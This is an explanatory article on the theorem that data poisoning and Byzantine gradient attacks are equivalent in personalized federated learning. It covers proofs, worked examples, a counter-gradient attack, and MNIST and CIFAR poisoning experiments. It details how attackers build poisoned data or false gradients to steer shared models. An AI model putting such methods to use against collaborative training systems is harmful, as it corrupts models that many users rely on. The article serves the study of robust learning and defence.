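# The equivalence between data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks

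## Three ways to corrupt a model that many people train

Data poisoning and Byzantine gradient attacks are two ways to corrupt a machine-learning model that many people help train. A participant can poison the data by supplying false examples for the model to learn from, or mount a Byzantine gradient attack by falsifying gradients, the corrections to the model that training computes from data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proved that, in a class of systems that give each user their own model, an attacker can use false data to bring the final shared model as close as they like to any they could force with false gradients. Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Oscar Villemaud, of the Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, published the result at the International Conference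 on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022.

### Learning from many people's judgments

On a platform that filters abusive comments, users mark comments as abusive or acceptable, and a program predicts these marks for comments nobody has looked at yet. A very simple program could turn each comment into a list of numbers (such as how often certain words occur), multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and hide the comment if the total is too high. The weights are the model's parameters, and learning means finding good ones. A recommender that uses past ratings to predict which videos a person will like can work the same way.

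The usual way to find them is gradient descent, which starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the users' marks. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step, and the steps repeat until the parameters stop moving. If the loss is convex, which means roughly that its graph is a single bowl, the descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

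All this could happen on the platform's own computers. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the data on people's phones instead, and called this federated learning. In the simplest version, the server sends the current parameters to the phones, each phone computes the gradient of the loss on its own data, and the server averages these gradients and uses the result to update the parameters. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), Google's keyboard Gboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition.

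One shared model serves people well if they more or less agree. Users of a comment filter disagree about which words are abusive, and a compromise between their views may please hardly anyone. Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, warn that a model trained across all devices can be so far from one person's habits that it is virtually useless to that person. But a filter that learns only from one person's forty marks will be poor too. Personalized learning aims to fit each person's model to their own views while still learning from other people's data.

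### The personalized objective

Suppose there are N users. User n has a dataset D_n and a local model θ_n, and all users share a global model ρ. The system looks for the values of ρ and of all the θ_n that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ_n L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ_n R(ρ, θ_n)

The local loss L_n measures how badly user n's model fits user n's data. The regularization term R is a penalty that grows as the local model θ_n moves away from the global model ρ. In the version that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse most closely, L_n adds up the errors over all of a user's examples, so it counts for more relative to R as examples accumulate. A newcomer with few marks gets a filter close to ρ, while a user with thousands gets one close to what their own data alone would produce. The global model appears only in the penalty, so a user can influence ρ only through θ_n.

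The form of the penalty determines how a local model's pull on the global model changes with distance. The squared penalty is λ‖ρ−θ_n‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and λ sets the strength. Its gradient with respect to ρ is 2λ(ρ−θ_n), so each local model θ_n pulls on the global model ρ in proportion to its distance, with no upper limit. For given local models, the best ρ is their average. With the unsquared penalty, λ‖ρ−θ_n‖, every local model pulls with the same strength λ at any distance, and the best ρ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the local models.

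For example, if ten users each have a one-parameter local model, with nine fixed at 1 and the tenth at 101, the squared penalty puts ρ at 11. The unsquared penalty puts it at 1, even if the tenth model moves to a million. A smoothed version of the unsquared penalty, λ√(1+‖ρ−θ_n‖²), removes the sharp corner where ρ and θ_n coincide and still keeps each user's pull on ρ below λ.

In *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020) observe that a large λ helps users with unreliable data benefit from everyone else's data, while a small λ suits users with plenty of good data. At λ = 0 each user learns alone. For the squared penalty, Hanzely and Richtárik proved that the local models approach the single model of ordinary federated learning as λ grows, at a rate of order 1/λ. Ordinary, non-personalized training is therefore the limit of large λ, and Farhadkhani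 and colleagues note that this is essentially true for the unsquared and smoothed penalties too.

A round of training now goes as follows. The server sends ρ to the users. Each user holds ρ fixed and improves θ_n, either by minimizing L_n(θ_n, D_n) + R(ρ, θ_n) outright, as Dinh and colleagues do, or by taking one gradient step, as Hanzely and Richtárik do. The user then computes g_n, the gradient of the penalty R(ρ, θ_n) with respect to ρ, and returns it. The server adds up what it has received and takes a step:

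ρ_new = ρ − η(g_1 + … + g_N)

With the squared penalty, the message g_n is 2λ(ρ−θ_n), which points from the user's model θ_n to the shared model ρ. The server steps in the opposite direction, which moves ρ towards θ_n.

### What a dishonest user can do

Suppose user s wants to corrupt the filter, for example so that it passes a certain slur or hides every comment that mentions a competitor's product. Farhadkhani and colleagues define three attacks, which differ in when s breaks the rules during the round.

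In data poisoning, s fabricates the dataset D_s and does everything else as prescribed. For the comment filter, this means marking comments falsely or inventing comments to mark. The software then fits θ_s to the false data and sends the resulting gradient. The attacker chooses the dataset once and cannot change it in response to how training goes.

In a model attack, s chooses a false value for θ_s in advance instead of fitting it. In every round, s uses that same value and computes the message from it correctly. The messages change from round to round only because ρ changes.

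In a gradient attack, s chooses its message directly, and may choose a new one in every round after seeing the latest ρ. The attack converges if the messages approach a limit. The server ignores any vector that no local model could have produced, which it can check without looking at any data. With the squared penalty, every vector passes this check, because any vector g is the correct message for the local model ρ − g/(2λ). With the unsquared penalty or its smoothed version, no honest message is longer than λ, so the server can discard anything longer.

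The attacks also differ in how they would fare under an audit. If an inspector asked s for the dataset and repeated the whole computation, a gradient attacker would have to produce data that account for every message sent. If the messages were picked freely from round to round, there may be no such data. The model attacker would similarly have to explain a local model that never moved and that came from no data. The poisoner could hand over everything and pass, because the computation was correct. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) describes cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that let participants show they executed their part of a computation faithfully. Such a proof would expose a false gradient, but it would not show whether s believed the marks in the dataset.

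The inspector can then only dispute the marks themselves, and s can always claim that they are sincere. That claim is hard to refute where no ground truth exists, as with the question of what counts as abuse. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that discarding a user's data as an outlier may mean rejecting a minority's point of view.

Data poisoning also works without federated learning. If the users give their marks to a company they trust, and the company minimizes the whole sum on its own machines, s has no gradient to falsify and no local model to hold in place. But D_s still enters the sum with everyone else's data, and if training runs to its end, the company reaches the same ρ as the federated procedure would have. Recommendation systems typically work in this centralized way, training on a record of what people view, like and share, which anyone with an account can add to.

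### Why "Byzantine"

The word "Byzantine" comes from the study of reliable computer systems. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how a system can keep working when some of its components send conflicting information to the others. They described generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, and the traitors ["may do anything they wish"]. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Later work mainly adopted their way of posing the problem, which is to require a guarantee that holds no matter how the faulty components behave.

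*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), also from EPFL, applied this standard to gradient descent. In its setting, a server combines gradients from n worker machines, up to f of which are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers know the server's rule, see the honest workers' vectors and can conspire. Byzantine behaviour need not be malicious; the paper also lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes.

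Blanchard and colleagues first showed that a single Byzantine worker can defeat averaging. If the server sums the vectors, an attacker who wants the total to be U sends U minus the sum of everyone else's vectors. The same attack works against any fixed weighting that gives every worker some weight. They proposed a rule called Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses only the vector with the lowest score. They proved that training then converges if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are accurate enough. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, a variant that averages several selected vectors and that practitioners often prefer.

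### The question in 2022

A guarantee against Byzantine participants also covers every weaker attack, including data poisoning. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who can send arbitrary gradients can imitate a data poisoner by training on false data and sending the result. Theorists had also proved limits on what any server can achieve against Byzantine participants, but these limits left open whether a server might do better against people who can only lie about their data.

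Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that an arbitrary gradient need not correspond to any valid data. For example, the gradient of max(x, y) has entries that are always 0 or 1, so an attacker who writes the message directly can report 7, but no choice of data will produce it. They considered writing messages directly a practical threat only on a tiny scale, because the attacker must break into other people's devices. They estimated that such an attacker could control about 0.01% of participants, whereas earlier work on attacks had assumed as much as 25%. Data poisoning needs no break-in, and fake accounts are plentiful. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019 alone. Gradient attacks, which had the strong theorems, therefore looked unrealistic at the scale theorists assumed, while data poisoning looked realistic but weak. Farhadkhani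 and colleagues' ICML slides described data poisoning as "Very realistic. But is it harmful?" and gradient attacks as "Very harmful. But is it realistic?"

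## What the theorem says and why it holds

Farhadkhani and colleagues state the equivalence in their Theorem 1. For any target model and any fixed datasets of the users other than the attacker s, some converging gradient attack by s makes ρ tend to the target if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset D_s brings the trained ρ within ε of the target.

### The premises

The theorem requires every local loss to be convex. A convex loss is at its global minimum where its gradients sum to zero, so the point to which ρ converges under a gradient attack also solves a minimization problem. Training on data solves problems of the same form, which makes the two attacks comparable. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) therefore describes the equivalence as proven in convex settings and treats neural networks as a separate question.

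The penalty must be the squared, unsquared or smoothed one. All three are continuous and grow without limit as a local model moves away from ρ, which keeps the solution bounded and prevents it from jumping when a local model shifts slightly.

The learning rate η must be constant. The server updates ρ by multiplying the summed gradients by η, so if ρ converges, the sum must tend to zero. If the learning rate shrank quickly, ρ could stop merely because the steps had become tiny, at a point that would not solve any minimization problem.

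The theorem requires the attack to converge, because a fixed local model can imitate the attacker's messages only if they approach a limit. This barely restricts an attacker who wants ρ to converge to a target. If the honest users fully re-optimize smooth losses in every round, their gradients depend continuously on ρ, so when ρ converges, their gradients and the message that cancels them must converge too. Farhadkhani and colleagues also prove that, under the squared and smoothed penalties, ρ converges whenever the attacker's messages do, provided the learning rate is small enough. But the requirement excludes attacks that keep ρ moving forever, for instance to stop training from finishing.

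The remaining premise, local PAC* learning, is a guarantee to honest users.

### A guarantee that attackers can use

Suppose each honest user has a preferred model, the parameters that reproduce that user's judgments apart from some noise. Local PAC* learning means that users can obtain their preferred models by supplying enough data. More precisely, for any group of honest users, any preferred models for them, any datasets from everybody else, and any ε and δ above zero, there is a number I such that, if everyone in the group supplies at least I honest data points, all their trained local models lie within ε of their preferred ones with probability at least 1 − δ. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard that dates from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, and the asterisk means that this version ignores how much computation is needed.

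Without this property, someone could mark comments for years and still have a filter that reflected other people's views. But the guarantee has to cover every possible preferred model, because the system has no way to distinguish sincere preferences from feigned ones. An attacker who wants a particular false local model therefore only has to answer queries as a person who sincerely preferred that model would. With enough answers, the system will learn that model.

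The guarantee also does not protect honest users from each other's data. The number I depends on the data everyone else has supplied, so a dataset that was large enough may become too small after an attacker adds more data.

### From a false gradient to a false model

An invented example shows how the proof works. The model has one parameter, and the only penalty is squared, with λ = 1. Three honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1, 2 and 3 whatever the value of ρ. With only these three users, ρ would be 2. A fourth user wants ρ to be 10.

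At ρ = 10, the honest users send 2(10−1), 2(10−2) and 2(10−3), which add up to 48. For ρ to stay there, the attacker must send −48. Sending −48 in every round is enough, because the server's total is then 6ρ − 60, which is zero only at ρ = 10.

A false local model can produce the same message. The correct message from a local model θ_s is 2(ρ−θ_s), which equals −48 when ρ = 10 and θ_s = 34. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 34 is 10. The two attacks take ρ to 10 by different routes, but the theorem concerns only where ρ ends up. If ρ starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first round takes ρ to 6.8 when the attacker sends −48. It takes ρ to 8.4 when the attacker holds θ_s at 34, because the correct message in that round is −64.

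Lemma 3 in the paper generalizes this step. Suppose the attacker's messages tend to g and ρ tends to ρ_∞. Because the learning rate is constant, the honest gradients at ρ_∞ must add up to −g. The attacker looks for a local model whose correct message at ρ_∞ is g. With the squared penalty, that model is ρ_∞ − g/(2λ).

With the smoothed penalty, an exact match may not exist. The correct message gets longer as θ_s moves away from ρ, but its length never reaches λ. At distance 7 the length is about 99% of λ, and at distance 71 it is about 99.99%. The server still accepts a message of length exactly λ, because it is the limit of messages that local models could have produced. An attacker who sends such a message can only approximate it with a local model.

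The proof must then show that a nearly correct message leaves ρ close to ρ_∞. In general, the honest local models also shift as ρ moves, so the proof minimizes over them for each value of ρ, which leaves a convex function of ρ alone. Near the solution, the curvature of this function is at least some μ > 0. If its minimizer were more than ε away from ρ_∞, its gradient at ρ_∞ would have size at least με. The attacker picks a local model that keeps this gradient to at most με/2, so the minimizer must lie within ε of ρ_∞.

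This argument needs the curvature that the squared and smoothed penalties provide. The theorem also lists the unsquared penalty, which rises in straight lines from its tip, like a cone. The lemma that establishes the curvature does not cover this penalty, so that case needs a further argument.

### From a false model to false data

The attacker now knows which false local model to install and has to do so using only data. A data point is a query, such as the numbers that describe a comment, together with an answer. The attacker collects queries and answers them according to the false model. By local PAC* learning, the trained θ_s then comes as close to the false model as the attacker likes.

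In the example, the attacker repeatedly submits the query 1 with the answer 34, and each copy adds ½(θ_s−34)² to the loss. The penalty pulls θ_s back towards ρ, so θ_s ends slightly below 34. With 100 copies, θ_s ends at about 33.53 and ρ at about 9.88. With 1,000 copies, ρ reaches about 9.99. For I copies, the gap between ρ and 10 is 12/(I + 1.5), so the attacker can make it as small as they like but never zero.

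Lemma 2 proves in general that a small error in θ_s causes only a small error in ρ, which is obvious in one dimension. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum when θ_s equals the false model. Outside a small neighbourhood of that minimum, the loss is higher by at least some fixed gap. Because the penalty is continuous, a small enough difference between θ_s and the false model changes the relevant losses by less than a third of the gap. The old minimum then still has a lower loss than any point outside the neighbourhood, so the new minimum must lie inside it. The same argument shows that the other users' local models also end up close to where the model attack would have put them.

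Local PAC* learning only ensures that randomly chosen queries succeed with high probability. That is enough for the theorem, because if a random dataset succeeds with nonzero probability, at least one successful dataset exists.

### From false data back to gradients

In the other direction, suppose training with a dataset D_s leads to a local model θ_s and a global model ρ. An attacker could instead discard the data and hold θ_s fixed from the start. This removes only L_s(θ_s, D_s) from the overall loss. That term is constant once θ_s is fixed, so removing it does not move the minimum, and the model attack leads to the same ρ (Lemma 1). Sending the correct message for the fixed θ_s in every round then counts as a gradient attack, and it converges if the learning rate is small enough.

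This shows that a gradient attack can reach every ρ that some dataset produces. The theorem also covers targets that datasets can approach but never reach. Farhadkhani and colleagues do not spell out this step, but it follows from their setting. As the datasets bring ρ closer to the target, the attacker's final messages approach the vector that would cancel the honest gradients at the target. The server accepts limits of plausible messages, so the attacker can send that vector from the start. In the example, the vector is −48, which takes ρ exactly to 10, although no number of copies of the answer 34 would.

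### Why linear and logistic regression qualify

The theorem assumes local PAC* learning, so its usefulness depends on whether real systems have this property. Theorems 2 and 3 prove that two of the most common simple models do, with any of the three penalties.

Linear regression predicts a number, using a weighted total like the one in the simple comment filter. Theorem 2 assumes that honest users draw bounded queries at random, that the queries vary in every direction, and that each answer is the preferred model's prediction plus random noise that averages to zero. Logistic regression predicts one of two labels, such as "abusive" or "acceptable". It turns the same weighted total z into a probability, 1/(1+e^(−z)). Theorem 3 assumes that users choose each label with the probability that their preferred model gives it. An attacker who relies on this theorem must choose labels the same way,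 using the false model's probabilities. Always choosing the more likely label would reveal the false model's boundary between the two labels, but not how large its parameters are.

Both proofs go through a condition called gradient-PAC*. Write θ† for the preferred model, r for the distance ‖θ−θ†‖, and I for the number of honest data points. The condition requires constants A and B above zero and α below 1 such that, with probability tending to 1 as I grows, every θ satisfies

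(θ−θ†)·∇L(θ) ≥ A·I·min(r, r²) − B·I^α·r

Dividing by r turns the left side into the rate at which the loss rises as θ moves directly away from θ†. The data therefore pull θ back towards θ† with a strength of at least A·I·min(1, r) − B·I^α. The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second allows for noise, which grows more slowly because it partly cancels out. The minimum accounts for logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped near θ† but rises almost linearly farther away, so the pull stops increasing with distance.

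The penalty pulls the local model towards ρ with a force that stays below some bound E, however much data the user supplies. At the trained model the forces balance. Once I is large, this gives

r ≤ (B·I^α + E)/(A·I)

which tends to zero as I grows. The proofs obtain α = 3/4 for both kinds of regression. At that rate, an attacker may need sixteen times as much data to halve the guaranteed error, whereas in the noiseless example the error falls almost in proportion to 1/I.

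The argument depends on L_n adding up a user's errors. If it averaged them, as in the framework of Dinh and colleagues, extra data would not increase L_n's weight relative to the penalty. In the example, ρ would stay at 5.2 however often the attacker gave the answer 34. Farhadkhani and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that a user who supplies more data is a more reliable source about their own preferences. They also compared sums and averages in a test with noisy labels, where one user had 60,000 images and ten users had ten images each. Linear classifiers reached 80% accuracy with sums and between 52% and 58% with averages.

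### One data point can be enough

In linear regression, an attacker needs fewer data points if they exaggerate the labels instead of giving exactly those the false model would give. Theorem 5 shows that, under the squared penalty, a single data point can move ρ exactly to any target.

Let g now be the sum of the honest gradients at the target. The false local model that keeps ρ at the target is the target plus g/(2λ). The penalty's gradient at this model is g, so the attacker needs a data point whose loss has gradient −g there. A data point with query g meets this condition if its answer is 1 more than the false model would give. In the example, g is 48 and the false model is 34, so the answer is 48 × 34 + 1 = 1,633. The loss ½(48θ_s − 1,633)² has gradient −48 at θ_s = 34, which cancels the penalty's 48. The paper's formula subtracts 1, but substitution shows that it must add 1. Subtracting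 1 gives an answer of 1,631, which would leave ρ at about 9.99.

The query can be smaller than 48, since only its direction matters. For example, a query of 1 with an answer of 82 also holds θ_s at exactly 34. An attacker cannot adjust the answer this way in logistic regression, because no label is more extreme than "abusive".

### Knowledge and reach

Theorem 1 states that a suitable dataset exists, but the attacker may not know enough to find it. To choose 34, the attacker in the example had to know that the honest gradients at 10 add up to 48, which depends on other people's data. The amount of data that local PAC* learning requires also depends on other people's data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) make the same distinction between existence and search in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, where the definition of a reachable target leaves open how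 efficiently anyone could find the data. For a single convex model that all users share, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) had already given a method that finds poisoned points one at a time, in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The model's distance to any attainable target shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of poisoned points.

The theorem also does not determine how far either attack can move the model. Under the squared penalty, an attacker can reach any target because the server accepts a message of any length. Under the smoothed penalty with λ = 1, the equivalence still holds, but the attacker's pull on ρ cannot exceed 1. The three honest users in the example would together pull with a force of almost 3 at ρ = 10, so neither false gradients nor false data could move ρ past about 2.6.

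The attacker's reach also depends on how much data they may supply, which Theorem 1 does not limit. For a single shared model, Lu and colleagues worked out what an attacker can do with a given share of the data. In linear regression, any share above zero is enough to reach any target, provided the attacker can make queries and answers as large as they like. In logistic regression, the share may have to exceed a threshold, which depends on the inner product of the target's parameters and the average gradient of the clean data at the target. If this inner product is positive, the poisoned data must cancel it, and each poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28. An inner product of 0.14 would therefore require about one poisoned example for every two clean ones. In the personalized setting, the attacker can keep adding data until there is enough.

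Capping each data point's influence does not always limit which models poisoners can produce. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proved that, in linear and logistic regression with enough parameters, poisoners can bring the model to any target even though a robust aggregation rule stops them from dictating the gradient.

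## What it takes to turn a false gradient into data

The attacker in the three-user example needed to know the sum of the honest gradients at the target. In federated learning, an attacker can find this sum by watching the shared model. Farhadkhani and colleagues built a gradient attack that does this, converted it into poisoned data, and tested both versions on images.

### Cancelling everyone else's gradient

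In each round, the server moves ρ by −η times the sum of all the messages. An attacker who knows η and the last two values of ρ can work out that sum, then subtract their own message to get the honest users' total. In the counter-gradient attack, the attacker assumes the honest users will send the same total again and sends the vector that would then move ρ exactly to the target.

The honest total changes as ρ moves, so the attacker usually misses. If h_t is the honest total in round t, the next global model is

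ρ_(t+1) = target − η(h_t − h_(t−1))

The miss is η times the latest change in the honest total. If ρ moves less from one round to the next, the honest total also changes less, so the misses shrink.

In the example, suppose the global model ρ starts at 2, the learning rate is 0.05 and the attacker's first guess for the honest total is zero. ρ goes to 10, 7.6, 10.72, 9.06, 10.50 and 9.57, and it converges to 10 while the attacker's messages settle at −48. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attack fails because ρ goes to 10, 5.2, 12.88, 5.39, 14.49 and 4.54, and the swings keep growing.

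Theorem 4 proves that the attack reaches any target under the squared penalty if the learning rate is at most 1/(3L), where L is the fastest rate at which the honest total can change as ρ moves. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex and smooth and that the honest users fully re-optimize their local models in every round. With such a learning rate, each step of ρ is at most a third of the previous two steps combined, so the steps shrink geometrically and ρ converges. In the limit, h_t and h_(t−1) are equal, and the formula puts ρ exactly at the target. In the example, L is 6, so the theorem guarantees success for learning rates up to 1/18, or about 0.056.

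The smoothed penalty has no such guarantee, because the attacker may need a longer message than the server accepts. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove only that if the attack settles short of the target, the attacker ends up sending the longest permitted message, which pulls ρ straight towards the target.

The attacker needs to know the learning rate and the successive global models, but nothing about anyone's data. Someone who only submits data to a company does not see those models during training. To find the −48, they would have to take part in a federated run first, or simulate one using a guess about other people's data.

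### Poisoning a digit classifier

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear classifiers and ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 classified as 0. Under the squared penalty, the counter-gradient attack brought the global model to this target, even though the experiment departed from the assumptions of Theorem 4. The honest users took only one gradient step per round, and the learning rate decreased over time.

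The next step was to replace the false gradients with data. Labelling random images, as in the proof, could require a great many. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead used images on which the false model is almost undecided between the ten digits, because its answers on them are the most informative about its decision boundaries. After training on 2,000 such images alongside 60,000 honest ones, the global model relabelled the digits as the attacker wanted.

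That is one poisoned image for every thirty honest ones, but the attack is harder than this ratio suggests. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check would have rejected them. When Farhadkhani and colleagues forced the pixels into the valid range, the attacker needed about 100,000 images even against only two honest users. That is more than all ten honest users in the earlier experiment held in total.

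Each poisoned image also came with a probability for every digit instead of a single label. An attacker on a real platform could imitate this by submitting the same image many times with different labels, but would then need many more than 2,000 submissions. The supporting theory also gives each poisoned image extra weight, as though someone had labelled it repeatedly, and this weight has to grow in proportion to the number of other users. In linear regression, a single poisoned point suffices, but with N users the size of its query grows like N and that of its answer like N², so it would stand out among ordinary data. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the attacker could instead use on the order of N² points with queries of ordinary size.

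Finally, training converged slowly, so they started it close to where they expected it to end. The experiment therefore confirms that training settles at the poisoned model. Because the problem is strictly convex, training from any other start would eventually get there too, but the experiment does not show how long that would take.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a second test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked only the last layer of a neural network that someone else had already trained. The earlier layers turn each photograph into a vector, and the last layer is a linear classifier of these vectors, so the theory applies to it. The attack succeeded, but the attacker supplied the vectors directly. A real poisoner would have to find a photograph that the earlier layers turn into the desired vector. The researchers acknowledge that this is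 not straightforward, though earlier research had managed it to some extent for certain networks.

### Why the proof does not cover whole neural networks

Local PAC* learning guarantees that the system will recover a user's preferred parameters, but in a neural network those parameters are not unique. If two neurons in the same layer trade places, along with all their connections, the parameters change but every prediction stays the same. A user's answers cannot distinguish the two versions, so no amount of data can guarantee that training finds a particular one. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the guarantee could be redefined in terms of predictions, but they do not prove an equivalence on that basis. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

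A false gradient is harder to turn into data when participants send gradients of the loss itself, as they do when everyone trains one shared network. In the personalized system, the squared penalty ensures that any message can be explained by some false local model, but a gradient of the loss has to come from actual data. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, while the network in their main experiments had 1.6 million parameters. A single image can therefore produce only a small part of the range of possible gradients. An attacker would need more than 500 images to have as many adjustable numbers as the network has parameters, and even then an exact match might not exist.

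### Imitating gradient attacks with images

Bouaziz and colleagues investigated how much damage an inexact match can do. For three known gradient attacks, they searched for images whose gradients came as close as possible to the false ones. To compare the two kinds of attack fairly, they gave both attackers the same access and abilities. Each could see the network's current weights, had a separate sample of similar data, and could prepare new gradients or images at every training step, but neither could see the honest data in the current batch.

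When the server averaged the gradients, all three direct gradient attacks kept accuracy at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even if the attacker contributed only 1% of each batch. This happened both with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the averaged gradient of each batch unchanged, and with Adam, which rescales the gradients before each step.

Images did almost as much damage when training used plain gradient descent and averaging. There, 1% poisoned images made three out of four training runs diverge, and every poisoned image was valid. These images imitated Little Is Enough, an attack that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. It shifts the average honest gradient modestly relative to the natural spread between gradients. At 1%, images that imitated the other two attacks only slowed training slightly.

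With Adam, the images mostly delayed training. The network reached its best accuracy of 67.1% after four passes through the data without an attack, but took 22 passes to reach 62.1% when a fifth of each batch was made to imitate Little Is Enough. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling prevents training from diverging as abruptly. Direct gradient attacks defeated Adam with only 1% of the batch, so false gradients were more powerful than false data in this setting. The result depends on the network. Vision transformers, a different kind of image model, also trained with Adam, fell to random-level accuracy when images imitated the other two attacks, but only at high levels of contamination.

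MultiKrum, a defence designed for gradients, gave partial protection. When set to tolerate up to 10% bad gradients, it almost never selected images that imitated the crudest attack when they made up 5% of the batch. But it selected 91% of those that imitated Little Is Enough, and accuracy fell drastically. The attack weakened when Bouaziz and colleagues required the poisoned images to stay close to real ones, and stopping training early also limited the damage.

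These experiments show that images can sometimes produce gradients harmful enough to ruin a neural network, but not that a dataset chosen in advance can do so, as data poisoning requires in the setting of Theorem 1. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their result as a worst-case attack, and leave to future work the case of attackers who can prepare data only a limited number of times. A poisoner who must choose a dataset in advance has to predict the result of training on the mixture of clean and false data. Lu and colleagues cite this difficulty as part of the reason existing attempts to lower overall accuracy with a small share of poisoned data have been "underwhelming".

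An attacker who can keep reacting to the model does considerable harm even by changing only labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studied an attacker who sees the model and changes the labels of some existing images in every round. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, well-chosen changes lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. The attack also worked on small neural networks when the server used robust aggregation, taking either the median of each gradient entry or the mean after removing the highest and lowest 10%. Its effect approached that of Little Is Enough, an attack that sends false gradients. The comparison somewhat favours the label attack, because it matches the share of changed labels with the share of malicious participants, and the label attacker may have picked those labels from a larger pool. El-Kabid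 and El-Mhamdi found that a larger pool often helped the attacker more than being allowed to change more labels within a small one.

### Where reacting during training makes a difference

Experiments had long found lower accuracy on new data under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, but researchers may simply have missed the best poisoning attacks. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved that Byzantine attacks are inherently more harmful, at least when attackers are numerous.

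Their proof uses uniform stability to bound the generalization error, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the honest participants' training data. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest training example with another and retraining changes the expected loss on any possible data point by at most ε. The average generalization error of such an algorithm cannot exceed ε. An unstable algorithm can fit chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data.

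In their setting, f of the n participants misbehave, and each honest participant has m examples. The server uses a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely and discards the rest. For convex, smooth losses whose gradients are never longer than C, training for T rounds under data poisoning is ε-uniformly stable with

ε = 2ηC²T · (f/(n−f) + 1/((n−f)m))

The second term would be there even without attackers. The first is the instability that poisoning adds, and Boudou and colleagues show that this rate cannot be improved. Byzantine participants can add instability of at least the order of √(f/(n−2f)) when f is at least n/3. If five of 15 participants misbehave, the expression for poisoning is 0.5 and the one for Byzantine attacks is 1. If seven misbehave, they are about 0.88 and 2.65.

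An example with three participants illustrates the cause. With three, SMEA averages the two closest gradients. Suppose that no data can produce a gradient outside the range from −1 to 1, and that the two honest participants send 1 and −1. A Byzantine participant can send 2.8, which is closer to 1 than −1 is, so the server averages 1 and 2.8 to get 1.9. If one of the first participant's ten examples then changes, lowering that participant's gradient from 1 to 0.9, the Byzantine participant can respond by sending −2.8 instead. The closest pair is now −1 and −2.8, which average to −1.9, so changing one example has reversed the direction of training.

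A poisoner cannot do this. Their data are fixed before training, so they cannot respond to the changed message, and their gradient can never exceed 1. Poisoned gradients also vary smoothly with the model, as honest ones do but Byzantine messages need not, so two nearby training runs receive similar gradients from the poisoner.

Poisoning still adds some instability, because changing one example can alter which gradients the server keeps. If the honest gradients are 0 and −1 and the poisoner's is 0.99, the server averages 0 and 0.99. If the honest gradient at 0 changes to −0.1, the server averages −0.1 and −1 instead. The average changes from about 0.5 to −0.55, which is a much smaller change than the Byzantine participant caused.

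Stability only limits the generalization error from above, so the lower bound on stability does not by itself establish worse performance on new data. Boudou and colleagues closed this gap by constructing a data distribution for which the error is exactly proportional to the instability. For that distribution, some Byzantine attack does more harm than any data poisoning. Apart from constant factors, the error it causes is at least (n−f)/√(f(n−2f)) times the error from poisoning. This expression is 2 when a third of the participants misbehave and about 2.1 at 40%, and it becomes large only as the share approaches half, reaching 5.2 at 49%.

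When fewer than one third of participants misbehave, it is only partly known how the two threats compare. Boudou and colleagues ran their construction for five rounds of training with 15 participants, one to seven of whom misbehaved. The Byzantine attack caused a larger generalization error than the worst poisoning at every number of attackers, including those below one third. But their best lower bound for Byzantine attacks in this range is within a constant factor of the rate for poisoning, and they conjecture that this bound is tight for SMEA with ordinary gradient descent. If so, a small minority of Byzantine attackers would be more harmful than poisoners only by a constant factor. For nonconvex losses, their upper bounds show a similar difference between the threats, but there are no matching lower bounds to prove that the difference is real.

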